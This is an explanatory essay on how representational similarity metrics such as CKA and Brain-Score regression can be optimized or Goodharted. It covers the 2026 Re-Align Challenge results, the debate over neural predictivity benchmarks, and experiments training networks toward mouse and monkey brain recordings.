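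Several newer results suggest that language training contributes to the scores. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations remained with fewer dimensions and a different similarity measure, and were specific to models trained on human language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports scores of 0.85 for Chinese, 0.59 for English and 0.54 for French from Baichuan2-7B, which was trained mostly on Chinese. LLaMA-2-7B, trained mostly on English, did best on English and worst on Chinese. Sentence length and position can't easily explain this reversal, because they are the same for both models.

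In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to be bad at predicting brain activity did worse on linguistic tasks than matched controls. If brain scores reflected only position and length, removing the models' match to brain activity should have hurt their linguistic performance less.

A model can get a high brain score without processing language the way the brain does. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found significant brain scores in Mandarin, English and French, but neither how unpredictable the words were nor how much a layer compressed its information could explain which layers scored best. Shared information about word meanings can account for much of the match.

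### The cheapest way to lower a similarity loss

Any change that raises the similarity score lowers a similarity loss, and gradient descent tends to make the changes that raise the score fastest with little harm to task performance. Such changes can exploit confounds or estimator bias.

The bias is especially large in training because programs usually compute the loss on small batches. With 64 images, 168 recording sites and a layer of 2,048 units, two matrices of independent random numbers would have a standard CKA of about 0.84. Real layers have fewer effective dimensions and start with lower scores, which can then rise without better correspondence. If the recordings are mostly noise, with a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimensions) of about 45, a layer with a ratio of 10 would have an average CKA of 0.34 with shuffled recordings. Raising the layer's ratio to 50 would increase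 the average to 0.75. The network could do this by making all 64 images about equally dissimilar, without learning anything about how the brain responds to them. Murphy and colleagues note that published studies using CKA to make networks more brain-like do not specify whether they used the debiased version.

A language model trained on the passage recordings could similarly raise its score by representing sentence length and position more strongly. If the sentences were split randomly into training and test sets, the model could also learn which sentences belong to the same passage. That would raise its score on the test sentences too, so the usual check for overfitting would not reveal the problem.

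Networks tend to learn easy features first. If an easy feature is confounded with the one that the brain area uses, learning it could remove most of the loss before the network learns the harder feature, and the remaining loss would do little to push the network toward it. For images, the feature that is easiest to compute might be color, brightness or overall layout. If a network improves just as much when it trains on pixel similarity instead of brain data, the recordings are probably not responsible for the improvement.

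## What won the 2026 competition to maximize and minimize CKA?

In early 2026, a public competition called the Re-Align Challenge made CKA an explicit target. It was part of a workshop on representational alignment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had two tracks (Re-Align, 2026). In the first, entrants chose 20 vision models from a list of 141 to make the mean CKA over all pairs as high as possible on a hidden set of images. In the second, they chose 1,000 images to make the mean CKA across the models as low as possible, and the score was one minus that mean. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds.

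Entrants did no training and could only select from fixed lists. This is weaker optimization than gradient descent, but they could submit repeatedly and see their scores. Re-Align counted 81 attempts in the first track and 90 in the second, and accepted five reports of up to five pages each after "a light review process". The reported scores are reliable because the organizers computed them, but most of the reports' explanations are untested.

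### The models that looked most alike

The same team won both tracks. Its report on the maximization track, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, appeared on the Re-Align website. There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 20 models from 141, too many to try, so the team computed CKA between the models on 5,000 images of its own and searched the resulting table. One part of the search started from the most similar pair and kept adding the model that raised the mean CKA most. Another swapped single models as long as the mean rose. A third, simulated annealing, sometimes accepted a worse swap to escape sets that no single swap could improve.

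The team had expected vision transformers to win because Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, had found that transformers clustered more tightly under CKA than convolutional networks did. But that study compared only a handful of models, on small CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to fit. The team also cited *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), which found that linear CKA separates model families well, by 3.91 standard deviations. This result doesn't show which family is the most uniform.

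The models from the search were instead mostly small convolutional networks, including several designed for phones, such as GhostNet and MobileOne. The two proxy columns give mean CKA on the team's own images at two resolutions.

| Set of 20 models | First proxy | Second proxy | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | 0.6750 | 0.6492 | 0.7587 |
| Larger networks of the ResNet family | 0.6973 | 0.6310 | 0.7363 |
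| Vision transformers only | 0.4933 | 0.3923 | not submitted |

The winning score of 0.7587 was well above the baseline entry's 0.5557 but only slightly above the best rival set's 0.7508. The choice of models from the pool could change CKA a lot. *Maximally Disagreeing Images* (2026), a report on an entry in the other track, picked 20 models for low similarity and measured a mean CKA of only 0.087, although it used the debiased estimator and different images.

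The transformers probably lost by less than the proxies suggest. The team never submitted its transformer set, but another team's hand-picked set of transformers scored 0.70 on the hidden test.

### Why dogs lower the score

For the second track, the winners started from the idea that networks trained to classify images agree on broad categories. Any network that can name objects places images of dogs near each other and far from images of cars. To lower CKA, the winners wanted images on which this agreement wouldn't raise the score.

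Their argument splits each representation into two parts, X = M + W. Each row of M is the mean response to all images in that image's class, and each row of W is the image's own deviation from the mean. Let H be the matrix that centers the data by subtracting the average row. The centered similarity table is then

K = H(MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ)H

If all the images share one class, every row of M is the same. Subtracting the average of identical rows leaves zero, so HM = 0 and every term that contains M disappears:

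K = HWWᵀH

CKA now depends only on how each network arranges images within the class.

An example with eight photographs shows how much this can matter. Four are of animals: one small and black, one small and white, one large and black, and one large and white. The other four are of vehicles with the same combinations of size and color. System A encodes animal or vehicle as 2 or −2, and size as 1 or −1. System B encodes animal or vehicle in the same way, but encodes color as 1 or −1 instead of size. CKA between the two systems is 16/17, or about 0.94, on all eight photographs. On the four animals alone it is 0, because A then distinguishes only size and B only color.

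The score on the full set is so high because CKA gives extra weight to components with high variance, and in image classifiers the class means can account for much of the variance. The challenge compared layers close to the output, where this effect is strongest. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that late in training, the responses to images of the same class move closer to their mean, while the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles from one another. If this process were complete in two networks, their similarity tables would depend only on which images share a class, so CKA would be 1 even if one network recognized dogs by their fur and the other by their outline.

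*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning image set, which contained only dogs and their wild relatives. The team searched all 6,250 ImageNet validation images of 118 dog breeds and 7 wild canids for the 1,000 that gave the lowest mean CKA across 25 of the models. The set scored 0.5544 on the official test, a mean CKA of about 0.45. The lowest entry on the leaderboard scored 0.393, a mean CKA of about 0.61.

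The derivation doesn't apply exactly to this set, because the 125 kinds of animal are separate ImageNet classes. Networks trained on ImageNet learned to tell them apart, so differences between the breeds' mean responses can still raise CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a later abstract by the winners, says the restriction "removes the categorical signal entirely", but it removes only the difference between dogs and everything else. The team couldn't use a single breed because the validation set has only 50 images of each. Subtracting each breed's mean response before computing CKA would have shown how much of the remaining 0.45 came from agreement about breeds.

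It is also unclear how much of the result came from choosing dogs and how much from the search. The winners gave no score for 1,000 random dog images, or for the same search run on all of ImageNet. An entry with no restriction on category, *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* (2026), came within 0.01 of the winners' score. It ranked individual images by how differently the models responded to them. Taking the top 1,000 gave 0.4782. Penalizing images that resembled those already chosen raised this to 0.5099, and using a learned measure of resemblance raised it to 0.5409. Requiring 700 of the images to come from ObjectNet raised it to 0.5447.

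That entry's results may still fit the winners' explanation. According to its report, picking only the top images tends to produce near-duplicates. If every network groups these near-duplicates together, the near-duplicates act like a class and raise CKA. ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints may also weaken the class means, because networks recognize objects less reliably from those angles.

The winners conclude that researchers who want to measure "genuine representational alignment" should use images from one narrow category. This is too strong as a general rule. The distinction between dogs and cars is part of how a system represents the world, and a metric that left it out would miss something that brains and networks may share. But when CKA is high on a broad set of images, we can't tell whether the systems' representations are similar in anything finer than the categories.

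### When the proxy and the hidden test disagree

No entrant could see the hidden images, so everyone in the first track optimized CKA on a proxy set and hoped the result would carry over. One team published four of its attempts in *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*. The team used two proxy sets of 500 images each, one from Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and one from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of very small photographs.

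| Set of 20 models | Imagenette | CIFAR-100 | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks and transformers, optimized on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Models with attention, optimized on both proxies | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Mostly convolutional networks with blurring layers | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The two sets with the highest Imagenette scores came last on the hidden test. The team's explanation is that convolutional networks and transformers represent ten coarse classes similarly but differ on finer distinctions. The class-mean argument supports this, because with ten well-separated classes, a few large differences between class means can make up most of the similarity table. The small number of images probably inflated the scores too, but it doesn't easily explain why they were so much higher on Imagenette than on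 CIFAR-100, since both proxies used 500 images.

Regressional Goodhart also contributes to such gaps, because a search favors sets with lucky proxy scores. Of the four sets, only the hand-picked transformers scored higher on the hidden test than on CIFAR-100. The team attributes this to CIFAR-100's low resolution, which it thinks suits transformers badly, and four attempts are too few to separate the effect of resolution from that of selection. The winning models came from a far more thorough search, yet their score rose from 0.65 on the second proxy to 0.76 on the hidden test. The winners suspect that their proxy images were noisier than the hidden ones.

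The selection effect is easier to see in the image track. The winners' first attempt used 11 proxy models, all with the same input resolution, and its score fell from 0.584 on the proxy to 0.547 on the test. Their final attempt used 25 models with varied resolutions, and its score fell only from 0.559 to 0.554. It did better on the test despite its lower proxy score because its proxy models were more representative of the full pool.

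A proxy can still be useful for choosing among models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) computed CKA between pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between these scores averaged 0.76, so models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another. The correlation was much weaker for unusual datasets, such as medical scans and aircraft.

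### Why did small networks win?

The winners attribute the result to limited capacity, which they say forces small networks into similar solutions while larger ones can diverge. They cite the blocks of similar layers in large networks, which differ between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that these blocks depend on a network's size relative to its training data. Small networks didn't have them when trained on CIFAR-10 but did when trained on smaller datasets.

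Other evidence suggests the opposite. Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that networks of the same design become more similar as they get wider. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, is that models converge on a shared representation as they improve. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses one argument for it, the "Capacity Hypothesis" that bigger models are more likely to converge.

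The competition's results conflict with the conjecture less than they seem to, because the evidence for the conjecture comes mainly from a metric other than CKA. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that better models agree more about which stimuli are nearest neighbors, but that the original study found only a very weak trend with CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for the effects of width and depth. Agreement about neighbors remained significant after the correction, but most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Large models could therefore agree about neighbors and still have a lower CKA than small ones.

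The winning set doesn't fit the capacity explanation neatly, because one of its members, VGG-11, has 132.9 million parameters according to Hugging Face's *Model card for vgg11.tv_in1k*. VGG-11 is an old design, and PyTorch's documentation lists its ImageNet accuracy as only 69.0%, so limited ability may explain the set better than limited size. Testing capacity directly would require varying the size of networks while keeping their design and training the same, which no entrant could do with a fixed list of networks.

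The team with the blurring networks prefers shared architecture as the explanation, since its more uniform sets beat its mixed one. But six of the 20 models in its best set combine convolution with attention. The overall winner mixed even more designs, including EfficientViT, which also uses attention, and beat the more uniform ResNet set by 0.02. Convolution seems to help, but the models don't need to come from a narrower family of architectures.

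In *Dogs aren't Cars*, the winners argue that small networks have no room for idiosyncratic features, so they represent little except the categories that any competent classifier learns. The categories alone can't explain the ranking, because large networks learn them at least as well. Ciernik and colleagues also found many pairs of models that did well on ImageNet but had a low CKA with each other there, so classifying well doesn't guarantee a high CKA even on a broad set of images. Researchers could test the winners' explanation by subtracting the class means and recomputing CKA from W alone. If small networks have only the categories in common, their advantage should disappear.

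The entrants did not rule out differences in training as an explanation. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained copies of one network, ResNet-50, with nine different loss functions. Using different losses lowered CKA between copies only in about the last third of the layers, including the one before the output, which the challenge typically used. The losses also changed how far apart the classes were in that layer. Ciernik and colleagues found that the training objective mattered more than architecture or size for whether similarities carried over between datasets. If the small networks in the pool were trained more uniformly than the transformers, that alone could have made them look more alike.

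## Has competition on Brain-Score produced better models of the brain or only better scores?

The Re-Align Challenge was a single contest in which entrants chose from fixed lists. Brain-Score has ranked networks by comparing them with brain recordings since 2018, and it accepts any network a researcher can build, so it offers a longer record of a field competing on a similarity metric. The platform grew out of Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT's *Brain-Score* page.

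### How a model gets its score

Each benchmark pairs a set of recordings with a fixed procedure for evaluating models. The people who submit a model also specify which of its layers to use, as the documentation of BERG, a tool that simulates brain responses with these models, explains. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, describe the calculation for one much-used benchmark, which contains the responses of 168 recording sites in macaque IT cortex to 3,200 images of objects:

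1. Show the network the same images and record the chosen layer's activations.
2. Split the images into ten parts, set one part aside, and use the other nine to fit a linear map from the layer to the recording sites. The fitting method, partial least squares, reduces the layer to 25 directions that vary closely with the recordings.
3. Predict each site's responses to the images set aside, correlate the predictions with the real responses, and take the median correlation over the sites.
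4. Repeat this for each of the ten parts and average the medians.
5. Divide by the noise ceiling of 0.82, which is the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials.

A score of 0.62 therefore means a raw correlation of about 0.51, so the network explains roughly a quarter of the variance in a typical site's responses.

Other benchmarks test behavior by comparing models with primates on individual images as well as on overall accuracy, according to slides from EPFL (2025), the Swiss university where Schrimpf now works. The leaderboard ranks models by their average over all benchmarks because, according to Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* page, the best model should explain all the neural and behavioral data.

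Averaging makes the ranking harder to manipulate. If there are 50 benchmarks, a trick that adds 0.10 to one of them adds only 0.002 to the average. But a model's average can also change when the organizers add a benchmark, even if the model stays the same.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Brain-Score now covers dozens of datasets. Version 2.0 added the human language system, and outside researchers can contribute their own data, metrics and benchmarks as plugins. On the neural leaderboard that Huang and colleagues examined, the top entry was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, fewer than the old VGG-11 network. When they ran seven architectures through the same IT procedure, the best and worst scores differed by only 0.074.

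Progress in computer vision stopped raising neural scores quite early. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf et al., 2018) found that the link between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its score weakened at about 70% accuracy. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* (2021) found no improvement in neural predictivity from AlexNet to the much more accurate Xception. It also replaced the linear map from network activations to neural recordings with a small neural network. This predicted the recordings considerably better, so a better mapping can raise a score without any change to the model.

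EPFL's *Scaling Laws for Brain Alignment* (2025) reports that scaling up models keeps improving their match to behavior, but their match to neural recordings levels off. In a follow-up with more than 600 models and eight datasets, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf found that more data, larger models and more computing power all improve alignment. The plateau may therefore depend partly on which recordings researchers use.

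### The charge of overfitting to a proxy

In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that the field never settled what makes a model of the brain good, but adopted neural predictivity as a proxy and then overfitted to it. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law. Another version, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, makes the same case a little more cautiously.

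Schaeffer and colleagues' main example comes from the medial entorhinal cortex, an area that helps animals keep track of where they are. Its grid cells each fire at regularly spaced locations that form a triangular grid across the floor, and they come in groups, called modules, with different spacings. Researchers have trained networks on navigation tasks and tested how well the networks' units predict recordings from this area. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the networks that best predicted the recordings did not match key properties of the circuit.

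A network's population score may drop only slightly even if the network fails completely on the best-known cells. Suppose grid cells make up 20% of the recorded neurons and a network cannot predict them at all, while its scores for the other neurons are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. The median over all neurons is then 0.55, compared with 0.60 if the grid cells are left out.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, regard the same brain area as a success for prediction. They point out that models containing only grid cells predicted the recordings poorly, because the neurons there are so varied, whereas trained networks predicted them nearly as well as one animal's recordings predict another's. They rely on a 2021 study led by Aran Nayebi, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The two sides disagree about what a model of this area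 is for. A network that predicts most of the neurons but has the wrong grid cells may summarize the population usefully, but it does not explain well how the grid arises.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a high score mainly reflects what linear regression favors. The property usually proposed is high effective dimensionality. A ridge penalty makes low-variance components hard to use, and a network that spreads its variance across many components has fewer of them.

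A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the recordings contain ten independent patterns. Suppose also that when a network carries a pattern with variance v, a ridge penalty leaves a share (0.5/(v + 0.5))² of that pattern's variance in the recordings unexplained. Each network below has a total variance of 10.

| Network | Effective dimensionality | Score if the brain's patterns are equally strong | Score if one pattern has 91% of the brain's variance |
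|---|---|---|---|
| All ten patterns, equal variance | 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| All ten patterns, 91% of variance in the first | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| The first five patterns and five unrelated ones, equal variance | 10 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The first two networks contain the same information, but when the brain's patterns are equally strong, the one with higher dimensionality scores more than twice as high. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues. The third network has the same dimensionality as the first but half its score, so dimensionality is not enough if the network has the wrong components.

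### The reply from the benchmark's defenders

Feather and colleagues dispute the charge of Goodharting, arguing that scores should have kept rising if researchers had learned to exploit the metrics. Instead, scores across several brain areas have leveled off or even fallen, and simple manipulations of a model have not produced a perfect match.

They add that the largest gains came from general advances in AI. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet predicted visual cortex better than earlier hand-designed features did, deeper networks then improved on AlexNet, and later gains came from self-supervised training, which needs no labels. Some of these models also developed brain-like features that the metrics do not directly reward, such as the edge detectors found in early visual cortex.

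Their next argument is that different metrics tend to agree. Studies of the rodent entorhinal cortex, the visual cortex of macaques and humans, and the human auditory cortex reached similar conclusions with regression and with metrics that don't fit a mapping between model and brain, such as RSA. The metrics agree on broad trends, such as which kinds of training work better, but not on every ranking. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, analyzed Brain-Score's vision data and found that neural and behavioral scores correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. A model with a high average can therefore do well on one kind of benchmark and badly on the other.

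Several metrics could also agree because they share a bias, and Feather and colleagues consider a possible bias toward high effective dimensionality. In the entorhinal data, a simple recurrent network had high predictivity despite a low participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality. They report that dimensionality also did not explain scores in human visual cortex under RSA, for current vision models under regression, or in human auditory cortex. They cite a mathematical theory of regression by Canatar and colleagues in which the score depends on how well a network's principal components align with the neural data. They also question whether high dimensionality is a flaw, since a brain may need it to support many kinds of behavior.

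These findings refute the claim that dimensionality alone determines the score, but they don't show that it has no influence, because the networks differ in their features as well as their dimensionality. If a researcher tested many networks like the third in the table, dimensionality and score would correlate only weakly. Even then, spreading out the second network's variance would raise its score when the brain's patterns are equally strong.

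### Does a plateau refute Goodharting?

A plateau would be strong evidence against Goodharting if researchers had tried hard to raise the score and failed. But according to Feather and colleagues, the big early gains came from networks designed for other purposes. This makes those gains more credible, because the networks got better at predicting the brain without being tuned to do so, but it is little evidence of what would happen if researchers optimized the score directly.

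Huang and colleagues applied such pressure to two trained vision transformers. At each step, they made a small change to the network's weights that raised the fit to IT recordings but hardly affected the network's outputs, then corrected any drift in the outputs with ordinary gradient descent. They also ran the method in reverse to lower the fit. Because partial least squares is hard to differentiate, they optimized the fit of a ridge regression trained on half of the images and tested on the other half.

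The leaderboard's top model had an official IT score of 0.618 at the end of the downward run and 0.719 at the end of the upward run. A smaller transformer, which had the lowest score of the seven architectures, ranged from 0.546 to 0.627. Both ranges were wider than the 0.074 spread across architectures. Each network's most likely label stayed the same on at least 94% of images.

Part of this movement was overfitting. On sites and images that the optimization had not used, the top model's range shrank from 0.10 to 0.039. Since some difference remained on new data, the upward run may have brought the network somewhat closer to IT cortex. But the remaining difference is about half the spread across architectures, and it arose with almost no change in what the network does. A lead of 0.04 on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one design or training method is more brain-like than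 another.

Nobody has shown that leaderboard entrants exploit this freedom. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that networks with the same architecture and training data tend to predict the brain about equally well, so ordinary training seems to use little of it. The early rise in leaderboard scores probably reflects better models, but the differences among recent entries are too small and too easy to produce to show which model is best.

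The falling scores need a separate explanation. Linsley and colleagues (2023), whom Feather and colleagues cite, found that image classifiers had become worse models of IT cortex as they became more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with successful gaming of the benchmark, or with contravariance theory, which predicts that harder tasks make solutions more alike. It also means that general advances in AI no longer improve the fit to IT cortex.

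Researchers have to compare high-scoring models on something the score leaves out to find out whether a high score still tracks its purpose. In August 2026, Dujmović and colleagues did this for Gestalt perception, the tendency to see separate parts as a whole. The title of their conference paper, which MIT lists among recent work using Brain-Score, states that networks that do well on a Brain-Score Gestalt benchmark do not support human-like Gestalt processing.

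### Comparing a model with a second animal

Feather and colleagues propose a different standard of success, which they call the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. For a complete model of an animal, the test covers behavior as well as internal responses. The researcher chooses a metric d and computes two sets of distances, after correcting for noise:

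animal–animal distances = d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals i and j

model–animal distances = d(M, Xᵢ) for every animal i

Here Xᵢ contains animal i's responses and M contains the model's. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

The second condition matters because many experiments include few animals. With three monkeys and a symmetric distance, each set contains three distances. There are 20 ways to split the six distances into two groups of three, so a one-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05. Since significance usually requires a p-value below 0.05, even a very poor model would meet the first condition.

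Another animal of the same species usually falls short of the noise ceiling, so a benchmark seems to have less room for improvement when models are compared with other animals than with that ceiling. Feather and colleagues estimate that models of macaque IT cortex have reached about 90% of the animal-to-animal level on the dataset behind the IT benchmark described above. They conclude that researchers need new benchmarks more than further small gains on this one. Models of the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex and the human auditory cortex, however, remain well below the level set by other brains, and Feather and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has not overfitted to all its data.

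They also argue that the test avoids Goodharting because it isn't tied to any one metric. This flexibility helps if researchers report several demanding metrics, as Feather and colleagues recommend. It could also make Goodharting worse, because a researcher who tries several metrics and reports only the one a model passes has optimized the choice of test.

### Patterns across brain regions

A model can reach the animal-to-animal level and still be unlike the brain in ways that a single score does not show. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Under regression, the best models' similarity to the brain scans matched or exceeded the similarity between pairs of people in almost every visual region. Several quite different models were statistically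 equivalent to the best one in most regions.

To separate these models, Höfling and colleagues looked at how well one region predicts all the others. They took a region in one person, scored its similarity to each of 19 visual regions in another person, and called the list of scores an alignment pattern. They then computed the same list for a model layer and correlated the two lists.

Suppose one person's V1 scores 0.6 with another person's V1, 0.3 with a later area and 0.2 with a motion area. A model layer scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 with the same three areas. An ordinary benchmark would rate the layer as equal to a human V1. But the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.28, because the layer predicts the other areas at least as well as it predicts V1. A good model of V1 should predict V1 better than it predicts later areas, which respond to more complex features.

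Human alignment patterns were highly consistent from person to person, and every model fell short of that consistency. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores, matched the human patterns poorly in most regions. Requiring a model to do well on both measures sharply reduced the number of candidates.

Höfling and colleagues focused on RSA for this analysis because the regression scores were saturated. They also compared the human patterns with the density of nerve fibers between regions in 1,065 other people. The patterns matched the fiber densities better than chance in six of the 19 regions, mainly early ones, so this check gives less support for the patterns in later regions.

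Moderate scores may mostly reflect general-purpose features that brains and networks both acquire from the regularities of natural images. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell et al., 2024) fits this explanation. It used language models, vision models and combined models to predict responses to 1,000 captioned photographs, and found very similar results for human and macaque visual cortex. Macaques don't have language, so something else must allow language models to predict their visual responses, probably the way captions reflect the structure of visual scenes.

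### Predicting the model from the brain

Brain-Score uses regression to predict brain responses from model features, so features that exist only in the model don't necessarily lower the score. In *Reverse Predictivity* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026), Muzellec and Kar tested the opposite direction, using responses from macaque IT cortex to predict the individual units of networks. Models that explained about 50% of the variance in neural responses often contained units that those responses could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

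Thobani and colleagues (2025) also recommend mapping in both directions in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, because this is how researchers would compare two animals. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) reduced the asymmetry by changing how a network's variance is distributed during training, so it is not a fixed property of artificial networks.

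Even when the forward prediction is good, the model units used to make it may not resemble the neurons. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) examined network units that respond most to particular categories, as certain areas of the human brain do for faces, bodies and places. These units lacked the brain areas' stable response profiles. They were also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those areas' responses, so the regression could use other units in the same layer.

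The model units that brain activity predicts well do seem to matter for behavior. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that these units accounted better than the poorly predicted ones for how well humans and macaques tell objects apart. Some of the poorly predicted units may still have counterparts in the brain, because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT cortex.

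## Do the benefits of training toward brain recordings depend on the recordings?

Most networks on Brain-Score were trained on an ordinary task and compared with brain data only afterwards. Some researchers also use a similarity loss to train a network toward brain recordings, hoping to make it more accurate or harder to fool. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, lists fine-tuning on brain data among the ways neuroscience could make AI safer, but says that researchers still need to learn when robustness carries over from such data.

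Several of these experiments produced better networks, but that alone doesn't show that the brain recordings caused the improvement, because almost any extra loss term changes how a network learns. Two kinds of control help test whether they did. A shuffled target pairs each stimulus with the brain's response to a different one, which keeps the general statistics of the recordings but removes their information about particular stimuli. A substitute target contains information about the stimuli from a source other than a brain, such as the pixels of the image or another network.

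### A target from mouse visual cortex

For *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice viewing grayscale photographs. Each session used 5,100 photographs, of which 100 appeared ten times and the rest once. They scaled each neuron's responses by its signal-to-noise ratio to reduce the influence of unreliable neurons, then centered the responses and computed the cosine similarity between those to every pair of photographs.

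Neural responses to a single showing of an image are very noisy, and similarities computed from them correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeated showings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities computed from these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averages. For the 5,000 images shown once, they averaged the predicted similarities across eight sessions and used the resulting table as the final target.

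They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, by adding a similarity loss with weight α to its classification loss. For images i and j, the similarity loss is

[arctanh(Sᵢⱼ in the network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ in the cortex)]²

The arctanh function stretches values near 1 and −1, so the same error produces a larger loss there. If the cortical similarity is 0.5 and the network's is 0.1, the loss is 0.20. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is still 0.4 but the loss is 0.85. The loss uses only similarities between different images, so it avoids the inflation that the diagonal causes in standard CKA.

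The network's similarity was a weighted average over five layers, and training also adjusted these averaging weights. The weight usually became concentrated on a single fairly early layer, which Li and colleagues think was the easiest to change. They preferred this loss to a regression loss because regression ignores more kinds of difference between network and cortex.

The classifier learned to classify grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs while also matching the similarities measured in mouse cortex between the photographs the mice had seen. At the highest level of random noise, it classified about 50% of test images correctly, compared with about 20% for a network trained without the similarity loss. It was slightly less accurate on clean images.

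Li and colleagues also tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a wrong label. The table shows the median size of that change over 1,000 images, measured in two ways. Larger numbers mean a more robust network.

| Target of the similarity loss | Largest change to any pixel | Root of the summed squared changes |
|---|---|---|
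| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled cortical similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| A layer of VGG19, an image network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Cortical similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled target produced about half of the improvement, although it contained no information about which images the mouse cortex treats as alike. The other half depended on the correct pairing. All of these networks were still very vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, reached 0.029 on the first measure, more than eight times the best value in the table. It protects less well against kinds of attack not included in the training.

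Li and colleagues did not get the same gain in robustness to noise when they computed the target directly from the raw recordings. They attribute this to the variability of single responses, which is plausible given the correlation of 0.39. But the successful target came from a convolutional network that had learned to imitate the cortex. Such a network tends to capture the simpler, more regular part of the relation between image and response, and this filtering may have contributed to the benefit.

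### The same robustness without a brain

Neurons in V1 respond to simple features such as oriented edges, so images with similar pixels may produce similar responses there. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, tested this with the mouse data and code from Li and colleagues. They measured pixel similarity as the cosine between the centered pixel values of two images. It correlated at 0.83 with the cortical targets, which means it accounts for about 69% of their variance.

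They then replaced the cortical similarities in the loss with pixel similarity. This helped somewhat against random noise and against the Boundary Attack, which starts from a large change that fools the network and gradually shrinks that change. It didn't help against adversarial images that Attias and colleagues had made for a different network.

A cruder version of the target worked better:

- If the pixel similarity is above 0.8, the target is 1.
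- If it is below −0.8, the target is −1.
- Otherwise the target is 0.

In practice the program uses values just short of 1 and −1, where arctanh is still finite. The network has to give almost the same response to two images with a pixel similarity of 0.9, and unrelated responses to two images with a similarity of 0.5. This network was as robust to random noise and the Boundary Attack as the network with the cortical target. It also resisted the adversarial images made for another network, and it handled blur, fog and other common corruptions better than a network without the similarity loss.

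ResNet18 can gain this much robustness without brain data. The mouse recordings provided a useful target but weren't necessary, so the gain in the original experiment is not evidence that the network acquired anything specific to brains.

It's less clear that the two targets work for the same reason, since different targets can produce similar robustness for different reasons. Two findings suggest a shared reason. Neither target helped against SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel or one spatial frequency at a time. Both also made networks rely more on low spatial frequencies, which carry the broad pattern of light and dark, and less on fine detail. Random noise and many adversarial changes consist largely of fine detail, so a network that gives it less weight will be less affected by them.

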